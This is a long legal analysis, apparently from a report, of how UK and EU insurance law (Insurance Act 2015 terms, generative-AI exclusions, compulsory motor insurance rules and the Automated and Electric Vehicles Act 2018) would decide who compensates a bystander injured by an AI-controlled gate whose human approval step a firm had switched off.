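In insurance law, a warranty is a promise by the policyholder that it will do something or that something is true. Breaking one used to end the insurer's liability for good. Under section 10 of the Insurance Act 2015, a breach normally suspends the cover until the policyholder puts it right. If an AI firm switched human approval off in March and back on in April, its insurer could refuse a claim for a March accident but would have to cover one in May.

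If a court finds that a term is a "mere condition", the insurer still has to pay the claim and can only seek damages from the policyholder for the breach, as Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains. Courts also interpret general safety terms in the policyholder's favour. In *Fraser v Furman* (1967), the Court of Appeal held that an employer did not break a condition to take "reasonable precautions" unless it was reckless, because otherwise a policy meant to cover negligence would cover very little. A firm that carelessly left an AI agent unsupervised might therefore keep its cover under such a term, but it would have a much weaker case if the policy specifically required a person to approve every command.

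### Exclusions and misstatements

To rely on an exclusion, the insurer has to show that the loss falls within the exclusion's wording, which courts tend to read narrowly. BTO's *'Makin' an insurer pay?* compares *Makin* with *Burnett v International Insurance Company of Hanover* (2021), in which a man died after door stewards ejected him from a bar. The UK Supreme Court held that the policy's exclusion for "deliberate acts" did not apply, so the man's widow could recover from the insurer.

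The insurer may also have a defence if the firm misstated or left out relevant information when buying the policy. The 2015 Act requires a business to make a "fair presentation" of the risk, which includes disclosing every material circumstance it knows or ought to know. Hopkins (2026) suggested in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a talk to the Lloyd's Market Association, that insurers ask applicants questions such as "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" A false answer could later reduce or defeat a victim's claim.

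The insurer's remedy depends on why the firm gave the wrong picture and what the insurer would otherwise have done:

- If the firm acted deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start, refuse all claims and keep the premium.
- If the firm made an honest or merely careless mistake, but the insurer would never have sold the policy had it known the truth, the insurer can still refuse all claims but must return the premium.
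- If the insurer would have sold the policy on different terms, it can treat those terms as part of the contract.
- If it would have charged more, it can reduce the payment in proportion. An insurer that charged half the proper premium pays half the claim.

If a firm truthfully tells its insurer that a human approves every command, then stops requiring approval a month later, that change alone does not make its earlier answer a misstatement. To rely on the change, the insurer would need a policy term about the firm's future conduct. Under section 9 of the 2015 Act, it cannot create such a term by declaring that the answers on the application form are warranties.

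### When the breach could not have mattered

Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 covers terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. An insurer cannot refuse to pay because such a term was broken if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have made the loss more likely, given how it happened. According to the Act's official notes, the insurer should escape liability only if the breach could have had some bearing on the risk of that loss.

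Suppose the gate firm had also failed to carry out the fire alarm tests its policy required. That could not have made the gate more likely to crush someone, so the passer-by would still have a claim. Switching off human approval clearly could have increased that risk. The firm might produce evidence that its employee approved every request without looking and would have approved the fatal one too. This probably would not be enough, because the test is whether the breach could have increased the risk, rather than whether it caused the accident. The policyholder has the burden of proof, and so does a victim who claims in its place.

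The question is harder when the user breaks only one part of a condition. Suppose a policy requires a certified employee to approve each command, and the firm uses an attentive employee without the certificate. The firm would argue that the missing certificate made no difference. But in *Mok Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), a High Court judge suggested, without having to decide the point, that section 11 concerns the effect of complying with the whole term. On that view the insurer could refuse to pay, because having a certified employee approve each command reduces the risk of a crushing accident.

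Section 11 also does not apply to a term that defines the insured risk as a whole. It does not help a firm that notifies its insurer late, because late notice cannot affect the risk of an accident that has already happened. Nor does it help against a blanket AI exclusion, which contains nothing for the firm to comply with. A firm can also agree with its insurer to give up section 11's protection, and the future victim has no say in that agreement. Sections 16 and 17 allow this if the term is clear and the insurer draws it to the firm's attention.

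### AI exclusions in 2025 and 2026

Many older policies cover AI accidents simply because they don't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers dislike this "silent" cover partly because one fault in an AI system can produce thousands of identical claims, which they have little experience pricing.

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so it would not affect a claim by someone hit by a gate. CG 35 08 applies to policies covering products and completed work, so a company that installed an AI-controlled gate could lose its cover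 once the job was finished.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the full definition). An agent built on a language model almost certainly fits this definition. A controller that only recognises vans through a camera might not, depending on whether opening a gate counts as a "response".

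The meaning of "arising out of" is also open to argument. Rosanes (2026) warns in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. American courts often read these words as requiring only a loose causal connection, although they usually resolve real ambiguity against the insurer. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that there was no leading case on the AI exclusions.

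Rosanes reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level filing records of generative AI exclusions through July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Rosanes also reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. These figures count filings, not policies as the title suggests. Ropes & Gray point out that insurers often file broader language than they plan to use immediately, so that they have the option at a later renewal.

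Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It also applies to a policyholder's inadequate AI procedures or training. Berkley designed it for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, which would rarely pay for a pedestrian's injuries. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote another exclusion, for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI.

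Berkley's exclusion, like CG 40 47, applies even to firms that keep a human in control, stay within approved uses or follow the developer's terms.

### Policies that do cover AI

Ropes & Gray report that some other insurers require firms to disclose their AI use and governance as a condition of cover, while others cap AI payments below the policy's overall limit. Requiring a firm to disclose how it supervises its AI is different from requiring it to supervise the AI in a particular way, but for a victim, a false disclosure may have similar consequences to a failure to supervise as required. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are writing express AI cover into their main commercial policies.

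A few companies sell separate AI policies. Armilla launched one with the Lloyd's underwriter Chaucer that covers damages caused by an AI system failing to perform as intended, according to *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer*. Armilla raised the maximum limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026 (Armilla AI, 2026). Its rival Testudo covers bodily injury from "reliance on, or interaction with, AI-generated outputs", according to Independent Agent.

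Neither description clearly fits the gate case. Testudo could argue that the passer-by didn't rely on or interact with an AI output, and the firm could reply that the firm itself relied on the agent's output. Armilla's test seems more favourable, since nobody intends an agent to close a gate on a person. But these descriptions are sellers' summaries. Any requirements about human approval, permitted uses or the developer's terms would be in the contracts, which specialist insurers generally don't publish.

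These policies also help only the victims of firms that buy them. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk evidence to underwriters, says most companies have not bought one (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

### Whether the law requires AI insurance

The UK has no general requirement to insure against liability for AI. The EU's AI Act does not require providers or users to carry liability insurance, but it does require it of the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Weil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that American lawmakers require insurance for certain AI applications.

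Compulsory insurance for an activity can still cover the AI used in it. Self-driving cars need motor insurance in Great Britain, and California requires companies that test them on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages. Some US states or other countries may have similar rules for other uses of AI. An ordinary British firm with an AI-operated gate does not have to insure against harm to passers-by.

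### What the passer-by receives

Suppose the gate firm has a voluntary policy with a £1 million limit, a court values the passer-by's claim at £400,000, and the firm goes into liquidation. Under the 2010 Act, she acquires the firm's rights against the insurer. The table assumes she also receives all of the firm's £50,000, which is generous because in practice she would have to share it with other creditors.

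| The insurer's position | Insurer pays | Firm pays, at most | Her remaining loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No valid defence | £400,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Firm broke only the fire-alarm condition | £400,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Firm broke a warranty or condition precedent requiring human approval | £0 | £50,000 | £350,000 |
| Notice came too late under a condition precedent | £0 | £50,000 | £350,000 |
| Policy excludes injuries arising out of generative AI | £0 | £50,000 | £350,000 |
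| Firm honestly misdescribed its supervision and paid £2,000 instead of £5,000 for the policy | £160,000 | £50,000 | £190,000 |
| Policy limits AI claims to £100,000 | £100,000 | £50,000 | £250,000 |

The original gate case falls in the third row if the policy makes human approval a warranty or condition precedent. The firm switched approval off, left it off for weeks and was still in breach when the gate closed. The passer-by's best argument would be that the approval requirement was a mere condition. If a court agreed, the insurer would have to pay her claim, so her £400,000 could depend on how a judge reads a contract she had no part in making.

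## What may an insurer not exclude when cover is compulsory?

When the law makes people buy liability insurance, it usually stops the insurer from refusing to pay a victim because the policyholder broke the policy's terms. The insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the policyholder. The rules are most developed for motor insurance. In the EU, a motor insurer must generally compensate an injured pedestrian even if the driver was drunk, had no licence or was not named in the policy. British law gives much the same protection but still lets an insurer limit a policy to certain purposes. These limits are the closest equivalent in motor insurance to an AI system's permitted uses.

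### How an insurer can pay first and recover later

A motor policy term can bind the policyholder and still have no effect against the victim. Under an Italian statute of 1969, for example, the insurer could not use any defence from the contract against the injured person, up to the policy limit. But it could recover from the insured whatever the contract would have let it withhold.

Emiliou (2026) sets out the statute in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou*. Advocates General give the EU's Court of Justice independent advice before it decides some cases. Emiliou points out that EU law calls such terms "void" in respect of victims' claims, but that "unenforceable" would be more accurate, because the terms are lawful and still apply between the insurer and the policyholder.

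If this rule applied to the gate firm's policy, the insurer would have to pay the passer-by the £350,000 that the firm cannot, even though the firm had switched off human approval. The insurer is better placed than the passer-by to bear that loss because it chose to do business with the firm and can spread the cost over many premiums. Policyholders who follow the rules would therefore pay some of the cost.

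### What Article 13 of the EU directive prohibits

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009) brought several earlier motor insurance directives together. Article 3 requires each member state to ensure that insurance covers liability for the use of vehicles based there. Under Article 13, an insurer cannot rely against victims on a policy term that excludes use or driving by:

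- people who have no express or implied authorisation
- people who have no licence to drive the vehicle
- people who have broken "statutory technical requirements" about the vehicle's safety or condition.

National legislation cannot impose these exclusions on victims either. Emiliou sees this as a sign that the rule has little to do with unfair bargaining. A statutory exclusion does not depend on what the parties agreed, and the victim usually has no contract with the insurer.

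The one exception is that an insurer can use the exclusion for unauthorised drivers against someone who got into the vehicle voluntarily, if it proves that the person knew the vehicle was stolen. A pedestrian hit by the same car keeps full protection. When a vehicle is stolen, member states can make a guarantee fund pay instead of the insurer, and can then make the victim bear up to €250 of any property damage. They can also relax the main rule to the extent that social security compensates the victim. A separate provision protects passengers who knew, or should have known, that the driver was drunk or drugged.

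Two of the three exclusions have obvious AI counterparts, in conditions about who may run a system and what training they need. The third matches less closely because it covers only statutory technical requirements. An insurer's own requirement that a human approve every command is not statutory, so an AI law copied word for word from Article 13 might not help the passer-by. For cars, the Court of Justice has largely removed this difficulty by reading the directive to bar more exclusions than the three it lists.

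### Drunk drivers

The European Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against Rafael Ruiz Bernáldez* (1996) concerned a Spanish law that excused a drunk driver's insurer from paying for property damage. Drunk driving was not on the list of prohibited exclusions, which was then in an earlier directive, so an insurer could have argued that it could use any exclusion not on the list.

The court held that an insurer may not use a statute or a contract term to refuse compensation to third-party victims of an accident caused by the insured vehicle, though it may have a right to recover the money from the insured. In *RoadPeace v Secretary of State for Transport* (2017), the English High Court quoted the earlier court's reasoning. If states could limit compensation to certain types of damage, victims would be treated differently depending on where the accident happened, which the directives existed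 to prevent.

The Advocate General in the case had also argued that the listed exclusions are objectively reasonable, since an insurer has good grounds for not wanting to cover unlicensed drivers. If even those exclusions cannot be used against victims, he reasoned, neither should an exclusion based on the driver's blameworthy conduct. He treated the list as a minimum, but thought it proper for the insurer to exclude the drunk driver's own claim to cover.

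The next case concerned whether the victim's own behaviour affected the insurer's duty to pay. In April 1997, a drunk driver in Finland crashed a car whose passengers were all drunk too. One passenger died and the others were seriously injured, including the car's owner, Veli-Matti Paananen. Finnish law denied insurance money to passengers who should have noticed the driver's condition, unless there was a "special reason" to pay. The trial court found a special reason to pay Paananen, partly because the driver probably could not afford to compensate him, but an appeal court disagreed.

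The European Court of Justice's *Katja Candolin and Others v Vahinkovakuutusosakeyhtiö Pohjola and Jarno Ruokoranta* (2005) ruled against the Finnish approach. National law can take a passenger's own fault into account, but a general rule cannot deny compensation for that reason or reduce it disproportionately. A court may limit the amount only in exceptional circumstances, after assessing the individual case. It made no difference that Paananen owned the car.

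If a passenger who accepts a lift from a drunk driver has this much protection, a bystander who accepted no risk has an even stronger case for it.

### Victims who let an uninsured person drive

Benjamin Wilkinson was insured to drive a car but let a friend drive it, knowing that the policy did not cover the friend. The friend lost control and hit an oncoming vehicle, and Wilkinson, who was in the passenger seat, was severely injured. In another case, Tracy Evans let a friend ride her motorcycle without thinking about whether the friend was insured. She was riding as a passenger when the friend ran into the back of a lorry.

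The insurers relied on a British rule that lets an insurer recover what it paid from an insured person who let an uninsured driver use the vehicle. Here the insured person was also the victim, so the insurer could have taken back all the compensation it owed her, leaving her with nothing.

In *Churchill Insurance Company Limited v Benjamin Wilkinson* (2011), the European Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow this automatic result. The directives distinguish only between the driver and everyone else in the vehicle, so an insured passenger has the same protection as any other passenger. This applies even if the passenger knew that the driver had no cover, because the only exception is for people who knew that the vehicle was stolen. The English Court of Appeal then had to reinterpret the recovery rule to comply with the ruling.

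This protection does not cover the driver. In a Dutch case described by Clyde & Co (2026), a driver wanted his own compulsory insurance to pay for his injuries. He argued that his passenger's actions had caused the crash and had in effect made him a third party. According to Emiliou, the Court of Justice's February 2026 judgment in that case repeated that the driver and the passengers are the only groups the law may treat differently.

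### Policies obtained by lying

In both Wilkinson and Evans, the insurer accepted that the policy was valid. An insurer has a more basic objection if the policyholder lied to get the policy, because many legal systems treat a contract obtained by fraud as if it had never existed.

*Fidelidade* (2017) arose from a collision that killed a motorcyclist and a car driver. The buyer of the car's insurance had given false information about who owned the car and who usually drove it, which made the policy void under Portuguese law. A Swiss compensation office had paid compensation for the motorcyclist's death and sought reimbursement from the insurer. As the High Court explains, the Court of Justice accepted that national law decides whether an insurance contract is valid, but held that the insurer could not rely on the invalidity against a victim, since that would deprive the directives of their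 effect. The possibility that a guarantee fund might pay made no difference, because the fund was a last resort for vehicles with no insurance contract.

In *Mutuelle assurance des travailleurs mutualistes (Matmut) contre TN* (2024), the European Court of Justice took up a harder case, in which the person who lied to the insurer was also the victim. A man identified in the judgment as PQ told the insurer, Matmut, that he was the only driver of a car, but the car belonged to another man, TN, who usually drove it and had a conviction for drink-driving. About a year later, TN crashed the car while drunk, injuring PQ, who was in the passenger seat. French law made the policy void because of the lie, and Matmut wanted the French guarantee fund to pay instead.

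The court held that Matmut could not use the lie to refuse to compensate PQ unless he had committed an "abuse of rights". This would require proof both that paying him would defeat the directive's purpose and that he had artificially created the conditions for claiming its protection. PQ seemed to have lied to get a lower premium for TN's car. He had not planned to be injured and then rely on EU law, so the court saw no abuse, but it left the final decision to the French judges.

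The court also held that France could not let Matmut pay PQ and then recover the whole amount from him over the lie, because that too would take away his protection. The judgment does not rule out recovering part of it from him, or all of it from a policyholder who is not the victim. If the gate firm lied on its application form, a rule like this would let the insurer pursue the firm for the passer-by's full £400,000.

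Marson and Ferris (2024), in *The Motor Vehicles Insurance Directive and the Nullifying of an Insurance Policy*, criticise the exception for abuse, fearing that insurers' lawyers will use it to reopen arguments that earlier cases seemed to have settled. Their fear has some basis, since policyholders do lie on purpose. But it is hard to see how an insurer could accuse an ordinary pedestrian, who has no connection with the policy, of abusing it.

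French courts have continued to extend the basic rule. *Les limites de la jurisprudence Fidelidade* (Droit des assurances, 2025) reports a November 2024 decision that an insurer could not invoke an exclusion for drivers below a certain age against a victim. The courts had already taken the same approach in 2022 with an insurer that had suspended cover because of an unpaid premium.

The protection does not extend to other insurers. In June 2025, France's highest civil court allowed an insurer with a void policy to seek full reimbursement from the insurer of another vehicle involved in the accident. The victim had already been compensated, and the directive does not govern how the two companies divide the bill. An AI law could likewise protect injured bystanders but leave the firm's insurer and the developer's insurer to argue about their shares.

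### A motorcycle approved for one person

The exclusion for breaches of technical requirements may be the most useful for AI safeguards, but there is less case law on it than on the others. It came before the Court of Justice in Case C-17/25, on which Advocate General Emiliou gave his opinion on 23 April 2026.

An Italian man died in 1998 while riding as a passenger on his own motorcycle, which was approved to carry only one person. His policy excluded carrying passengers unlawfully. The insurer accepted that his relatives could claim compensation for his death. But it argued that he would have owed the money back for breaking the policy, and that his relatives had inherited this debt. The Italian courts agreed and ordered the relatives to repay what they had received.

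Years into the litigation, the relatives argued for the first time that the exclusion had no effect against them under EU law. Italian procedure barred this argument because an earlier judgment had settled the insurer's right to recover. The main question was whether EU law required the Italian courts to reopen that judgment.

Emiliou advised that it did not, as long as the relatives had had a real opportunity to raise the point earlier. Courts must sometimes check consumer contracts for unfair terms even when nobody asks them to, and he considered extending this duty to motor insurance. He accepted that accident victims can be worse informed than consumers, since a victim typically doesn't know who the insurer is, let alone what the policy says. But he thought the duty belonged to consumer law, which is meant to stop businesses from using unfair terms at all.

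The opinion gives little guidance on what counts as a technical requirement and does not decide, for example, whether disabling a safety system would qualify. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If it agrees with Emiliou, a victim with a good answer to an exclusion could still lose by raising it too late. A bystander injured by an AI system would face the same risk unless the law gave her prompt access to the policy.

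If a country has failed to put the directive into national law properly, victims can't enforce it directly against a private insurer, as Emiliou notes, but they may be able to claim damages from the state. Marson and Ferris cite *Delaney v Secretary of State for Transport* (2015), in which a British claimant won such damages.

### Sections 148 to 152 of the Road Traffic Act

In Great Britain, section 143 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to use a motor vehicle on a road or other public place without insurance for that use, and section 145 states what the insurance must cover. The Act requires insurance for a person's use of a vehicle, whereas many European countries require it for the vehicle itself. This difference matters when a policy covers only journeys made for certain purposes.

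Section 148 lists restrictions that have no effect on the liabilities a driver must insure. They include restrictions based on:

- the driver's age or physical or mental condition
- the condition of the vehicle
- the number of people or the weight of the goods it carries
- the times when, or the areas where, someone uses it
- whether it carries particular equipment.

If a van with worn brakes hits a pedestrian, the insurer can't use a roadworthiness condition in the policy to refuse to pay her. Section 148 lets the insurer recover the money from the driver, so the condition still affects who pays in the end.

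The same section deals with late notice by the policyholder, which defeated Daniel Makin's claim against the security company's insurer. In compulsory motor insurance, the insurer can't escape liability on the ground that the policyholder did or failed to do something after the accident. But section 152 requires the injured person to notify the insurer of her lawsuit no later than seven days after it begins.

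Section 149 prevents a driver from relying on a passenger's agreement to accept the risk of negligence. Under section 150, a car-sharing journey counts as private use, even if the policy excludes carrying people for payment, as long as passengers pay no more than the running costs and certain other requirements are met. This suggests that insurers can sometimes enforce limits on what a vehicle is used for, since Parliament would otherwise have had little need for the rule.

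Section 151 then lets a victim who has a judgment against the driver require the insurer to pay it, even if the insurer was entitled to cancel the policy. The insurer must treat the policy as if it covered every driver, so it has to pay when a thief or a driver not named in the policy causes the accident. It must also ignore any requirement that the driver hold a licence. It does not have to pay people who chose to travel in a vehicle they knew, or had reason to believe, was stolen.

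After paying for harm caused by an uninsured driver, the insurer can recover the money from that driver or from an insured person who caused or permitted the use of the vehicle. An equivalent rule for AI might let an insurer pursue both an unauthorised employee who ran an agent and the firm that gave the employee the password.

Victims can also sue a motor insurer directly under regulations made in 2002, without first getting a judgment against the driver. The policyholder doesn't have to be insolvent, unlike under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010. The regulations make the insurer liable to the extent that it is liable to the insured person. The High Court read this generously to victims in *RoadPeace*, although the wording might seem to allow the insurer all its policy defences. It thought it would be strange if an insurer could use a defence in a direct claim that it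 could not use after a judgment against the driver.

Section 152 used to let an insurer avoid paying under section 151 by obtaining a court declaration, even after the accident, that the policyholder had lied or withheld important information. The government accepted in *RoadPeace* that this was incompatible with EU law after *Fidelidade*. Since regulations changed the rule in 2019, the insurer must have obtained the declaration before the accident. Marson and Ferris say the change effectively ended the practice.

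### Limits on the purpose of use

Many British motor policies cover only "social, domestic and pleasure" use, sometimes with commuting added. RoadPeace, a charity for road crash victims, argued that EU law prohibited insurers from relying on such limits against victims. It reasoned that the vehicle had an insurance policy, and that the Court of Justice had repeatedly said an insurer could not use the policy's terms to refuse a victim.

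The government and the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, distinguished between journeys that a policy never covered and journeys for which the insurer withdraws cover because of how someone drove. A driver who carries goods for payment on a social-use policy falls into the first category, because the policy does not cover that use.

Mr Justice Ouseley said he would have had "considerable reservations" about whether the European cases allowed this distinction, given how broadly they protect victims. He found it particularly hard to see an exclusion for "road rage" as a limit on purpose, because it concerns the manner of driving. But he followed several Court of Appeal decisions, including *EUI v Bristol Alliance* (2012), a case about deliberate damage, and held that purpose limits were lawful.

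One practical reason given in the decisions was that motorists can choose cover that suits their needs and pay less for it. Another was that if a social-use policy always counted as insurance for business journeys, a driver without business cover might no longer be committing an offence. Ouseley added that requiring cover for every possible use would make insurance more expensive and might lead some people to go without it. He thought the Court of Justice would have said so clearly if it had meant to outlaw such a long-standing practice.

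He also relied on the victim still being paid. Suppose a man with a social-use policy knocks down a pedestrian while delivering parcels. His insurer does not have to pay her under section 151, so her claim goes to the MIB. The MIB's rules usually make the same insurer handle and pay the claim on the MIB's behalf, and the driver may face prosecution. Marson and Ferris consider the MIB procedure less favourable to victims than a claim against an ordinary insurer.

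*RoadPeace* applied EU law as it bound the UK at the time. The UK left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, so most challenges to purpose limits based on EU law are now much weaker in Britain. The position within the EU is less certain. Ouseley found no European ruling that directly addressed a purpose limit, but the general language of *Ruiz Bernáldez* and *Churchill* suggests that the insurer should pay.

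Purpose limits matter even more for AI than for cars, because a general-purpose model can do so many things. An insurer might cover a firm's agent for answering emails and scheduling deliveries, but not for moving machinery. If the firm used it to move machinery anyway and a passer-by was hurt, copying Britain's list of ineffective exclusions would leave her without insurance money unless somebody also created an AI equivalent of the MIB. The list alone would protect her only from smaller breaches.

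Insurers could also rewrite safety conditions as purpose limits. A policy might require the firm to have a person approve every command, or it might describe the insured activity as "human-approved gate operation". The firm's obligation is practically the same either way, but a court following *RoadPeace* might let the insurer refuse to pay under the second wording and not the first. A legislator who wanted to prevent this would have to classify terms by their effect rather than their label.

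The law must also define which activities need insurance, and this can matter as much to victims as any exclusion. In *Vnuk* (2014), a tractor reversing in a Slovenian farmyard pushed a trailer into a ladder and injured the man standing on it. The Court of Justice held that compulsory insurance had to cover any use consistent with a vehicle's normal function, even on private land. British law required cover only on roads and in other public places, and Parliament ended the effect of *Vnuk* on British law in 2022. For an AI agent, a law might base the requirement on the kind of equipment the agent controls or on whether members of the public are nearby.

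### American lorries and British employers

Some other forms of compulsory insurance work similarly. Many American lorry companies that operate between states must add a federal form called MCS-90 to their liability policies. In it, the insurer promises to pay a final court judgment for negligence, up to the amount stated on the form, even if the company broke a condition of the policy or never listed the lorry on it. The company promises to reimburse the insurer for any payment the insurer would not otherwise have owed.

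The minimum for ordinary freight is $750,000, and it rises to $5 million for some dangerous cargo. Many American courts apply the form only if the policy itself doesn't cover the accident and other insurance doesn't meet the federal minimum. A victim with a $2 million judgment may therefore receive only $750,000 from an insurer whose policy had a much higher limit. The form doesn't cover cargo or the company's own employees. It is attractive as a model for AI mainly because a regulator could require insurers to add a similar page to policies they already sell.

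British employers must insure against liability for injuries to their employees, normally for at least £5 million. Under 1998 regulations, a policy may not release the insurer because the employer failed to take reasonable care of employees, broke safety legislation, did not keep specified records or did something wrong after the accident. The policy may still require the employer to repay the insurer.

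If the gate had closed on one of the firm's employees at work, the firm's employers' liability insurer probably could not have refused to pay on the ground that human approval was switched off. The regulations apply to a prohibited condition "in whatever terms" the insurer writes it, and a duty to approve every command looks like a specific version of a duty to take care. The passer-by injured by the same gate has no comparable protection, although she had less to do with the firm than an employee would.

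The employers' rules are weaker than the motor rules in some respects. They contain no equivalent of section 151, so an employee generally needs the 2010 Act to claim directly against the insurer. They do not expressly stop an insurer from limiting the policy to certain kinds of work, and there is no general fund for employees whose employers have no insurance.

### How AI conditions compare with motor terms

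The table applies the motor rules to common AI deployment conditions. It assumes that the user is liable, the victim is a bystander, the activity must be insured by law and the condition is part of the policy. "Bureau" means a guarantee fund such as the MIB.

| AI deployment condition | Nearest motor term | Who pays the victim in the EU | Who pays the victim in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved staff may run the system | Only named drivers may drive | Insurer | Insurer |
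| The operator must have a qualification | The driver must have a licence | Insurer | Insurer |
| The stop button and force limiter must work | The vehicle must be roadworthy or carry certain equipment | Insurer | Insurer |
| Use is limited to certain sites or hours | Use is limited to certain areas or times | Insurer, under the court's general rule | Insurer |
| Use is limited to permitted purposes | Social, domestic and pleasure use only | Probably the insurer | Bureau, usually through the same insurer |
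| The firm must describe its supervision truthfully | The policyholder must name the usual driver | Insurer | Insurer, unless it obtained a declaration before the accident |
| The firm must report accidents promptly | The policyholder must report accidents promptly | Insurer, under the court's general rule | Insurer, if the victim notifies it of her lawsuit in time |
| A human must approve each command | No close match | Probably the insurer | Insurer or bureau |
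| The policy excludes all AI use | The vehicle has no policy | Bureau | Bureau |

A requirement for human approval is hard to match to a motor insurance condition because a car driver is normally in control all the time. If approval is a built-in control that the firm disabled, the breach resembles missing safety equipment, and section 148 would probably prevent a British insurer from relying on it. If the condition mainly requires an employee to pay attention, it resembles a duty to drive carefully, which is not on the section 148 list. The insurer might then have a defence to a direct claim, leaving the victim to claim from the bureau. Cars offer a closer comparison for a user who rewrites the system, because British law on self-driving cars has its own rule for altered software.

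The last row is the weakest comparison, because a driver with no motor policy is breaking the law, while a firm whose general liability policy excludes AI usually is not. The bureau exists partly because some people drive uninsured. To put the firm's victims in the same position as road victims, legislators would have to require AI cover for the activity as well as restrict exclusions.

None of these rules currently helps the passer-by, because they apply to vehicles and she was hurt by a gate. If the firm's agent had instead driven an insured delivery van into her on the same pavement, she would have had a claim on compulsory insurance for the full £400,000.

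## What does the law on self-driving cars say about forbidden software changes?

Under British law, if the owner of a self-driving car installs forbidden software and the car then hits a pedestrian, the insurer must compensate the pedestrian. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the owner, and can refuse to pay for the owner's injuries. These rules are in Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which has been in force since April 2021. No court appears to have applied them yet, mainly because Britain has had almost no cars that they cover.

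Ordinary motor insurance pays when a driver is legally responsible for an accident. If a car drives itself into someone, there may be no careless driver, and the victim might only be able to sue the manufacturer. The government gives this as the reason for making the insurer pay first in its explanatory notes to the Act.

### How sections 2 to 5 work

Section 2 makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective, and the car need only have partly caused the accident. The insurer must pay for death, injury and most property damage. It must also compensate the person in the driver's seat, whom compulsory motor insurance doesn't normally protect.

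A car is "driving itself" if nobody is controlling it, nobody needs to monitor it, and it is on a government list of vehicles that can drive themselves safely. A car that steers itself but needs an attentive driver does not qualify.

The insurer cannot limit its liability through a policy term or "in any other way", except as section 4 allows. Under section 3, victims receive less if their own carelessness contributed to the accident. The person in charge of the car receives nothing under section 2 if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting it start driving itself at the wrong time.

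Under section 4, the policy may exclude or limit compensation for an insured person who causes an accident as a direct result of making software alterations that the policy prohibits or failing to install safety-critical updates. The insurer must still compensate a stranger without any such exclusion or limit, and can then recover the money from the insured person to the extent that the policy provides.

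Section 5 lets the insurer claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. That party owes the insurer whatever it would have owed the victim. The insurer can claim once a judgment, arbitration award or binding settlement has fixed its own liability. In Scotland, the Act's schedule then gives it two years to sue. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, it must give the difference to the victim.

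### What the insured person must have known

An insurer can rely on a prohibited alteration against a policyholder who made it or knew about it, even if the policyholder didn't know that the policy prohibited it. The insurer can rely on it against someone else the policy covers, such as the policyholder's wife, only if she made the alteration or knew about it, and also knew at the time of the accident that the policy prohibited it. The difference seems fair, since the policyholder bought the insurance and she may never have seen the contract.

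For updates, the test is the same for everyone insured. The insurer must show that the person knew, or should reasonably have known, that the missing update was safety-critical, meaning that the car was unsafe to use without it. The law firm Taylor Wessing asks who is responsible for updates when several people use a car that none of them owns. The Act does not specify this, so someone who borrows a car and ignores a clear warning on its screen might lose her cover even if she assumed the owner would deal with it.

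### Four accidents

Suppose the government has approved a car to drive itself only on motorways. The owner installs software that lets it drive itself in towns too, although his insurance policy prohibits this. The altered car goes through a red light and crashes. In each case below, the injured person's losses are £400,000 and the owner has £50,000.

The insurer can refuse to pay an injured owner if the policy contains the exclusion that section 4 permits, even if he never read the policy.

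**His wife is injured.** She is insured to drive the car and was in charge of it, but knew nothing about the new software. The insurer must pay her £400,000, and would have to even if she had watched him install the software, as long as she didn't know that the policy prohibited it.

The insurer may find it harder to recover this money than money paid to a stranger, because the right of recovery in section 4 covers only payments to people not insured under the policy. It could try section 5 instead, by showing that the owner was negligent towards his wife, but he might reply that his policy covers that liability.

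**A pedestrian is injured.** The insurer must pay her £400,000, whatever the owner or his wife knew. It can then claim from the owner under section 4, but will collect no more than £50,000. It cannot use section 4 to recover anything from the wife, who did not know about the alteration.

**The car is uninsured.** If the owner had let his policy lapse, the pedestrian would have no insurer to claim from under section 2. That section makes the owner of an uninsured vehicle liable in the insurer's place only if the owner is a public body or is otherwise exempt from buying motor insurance. The pedestrian would have to prove that the owner was negligent, which should be fairly easy here, but he could pay her only £50,000. If an unaltered car had malfunctioned, she might not be able to prove that he had done anything wrong.

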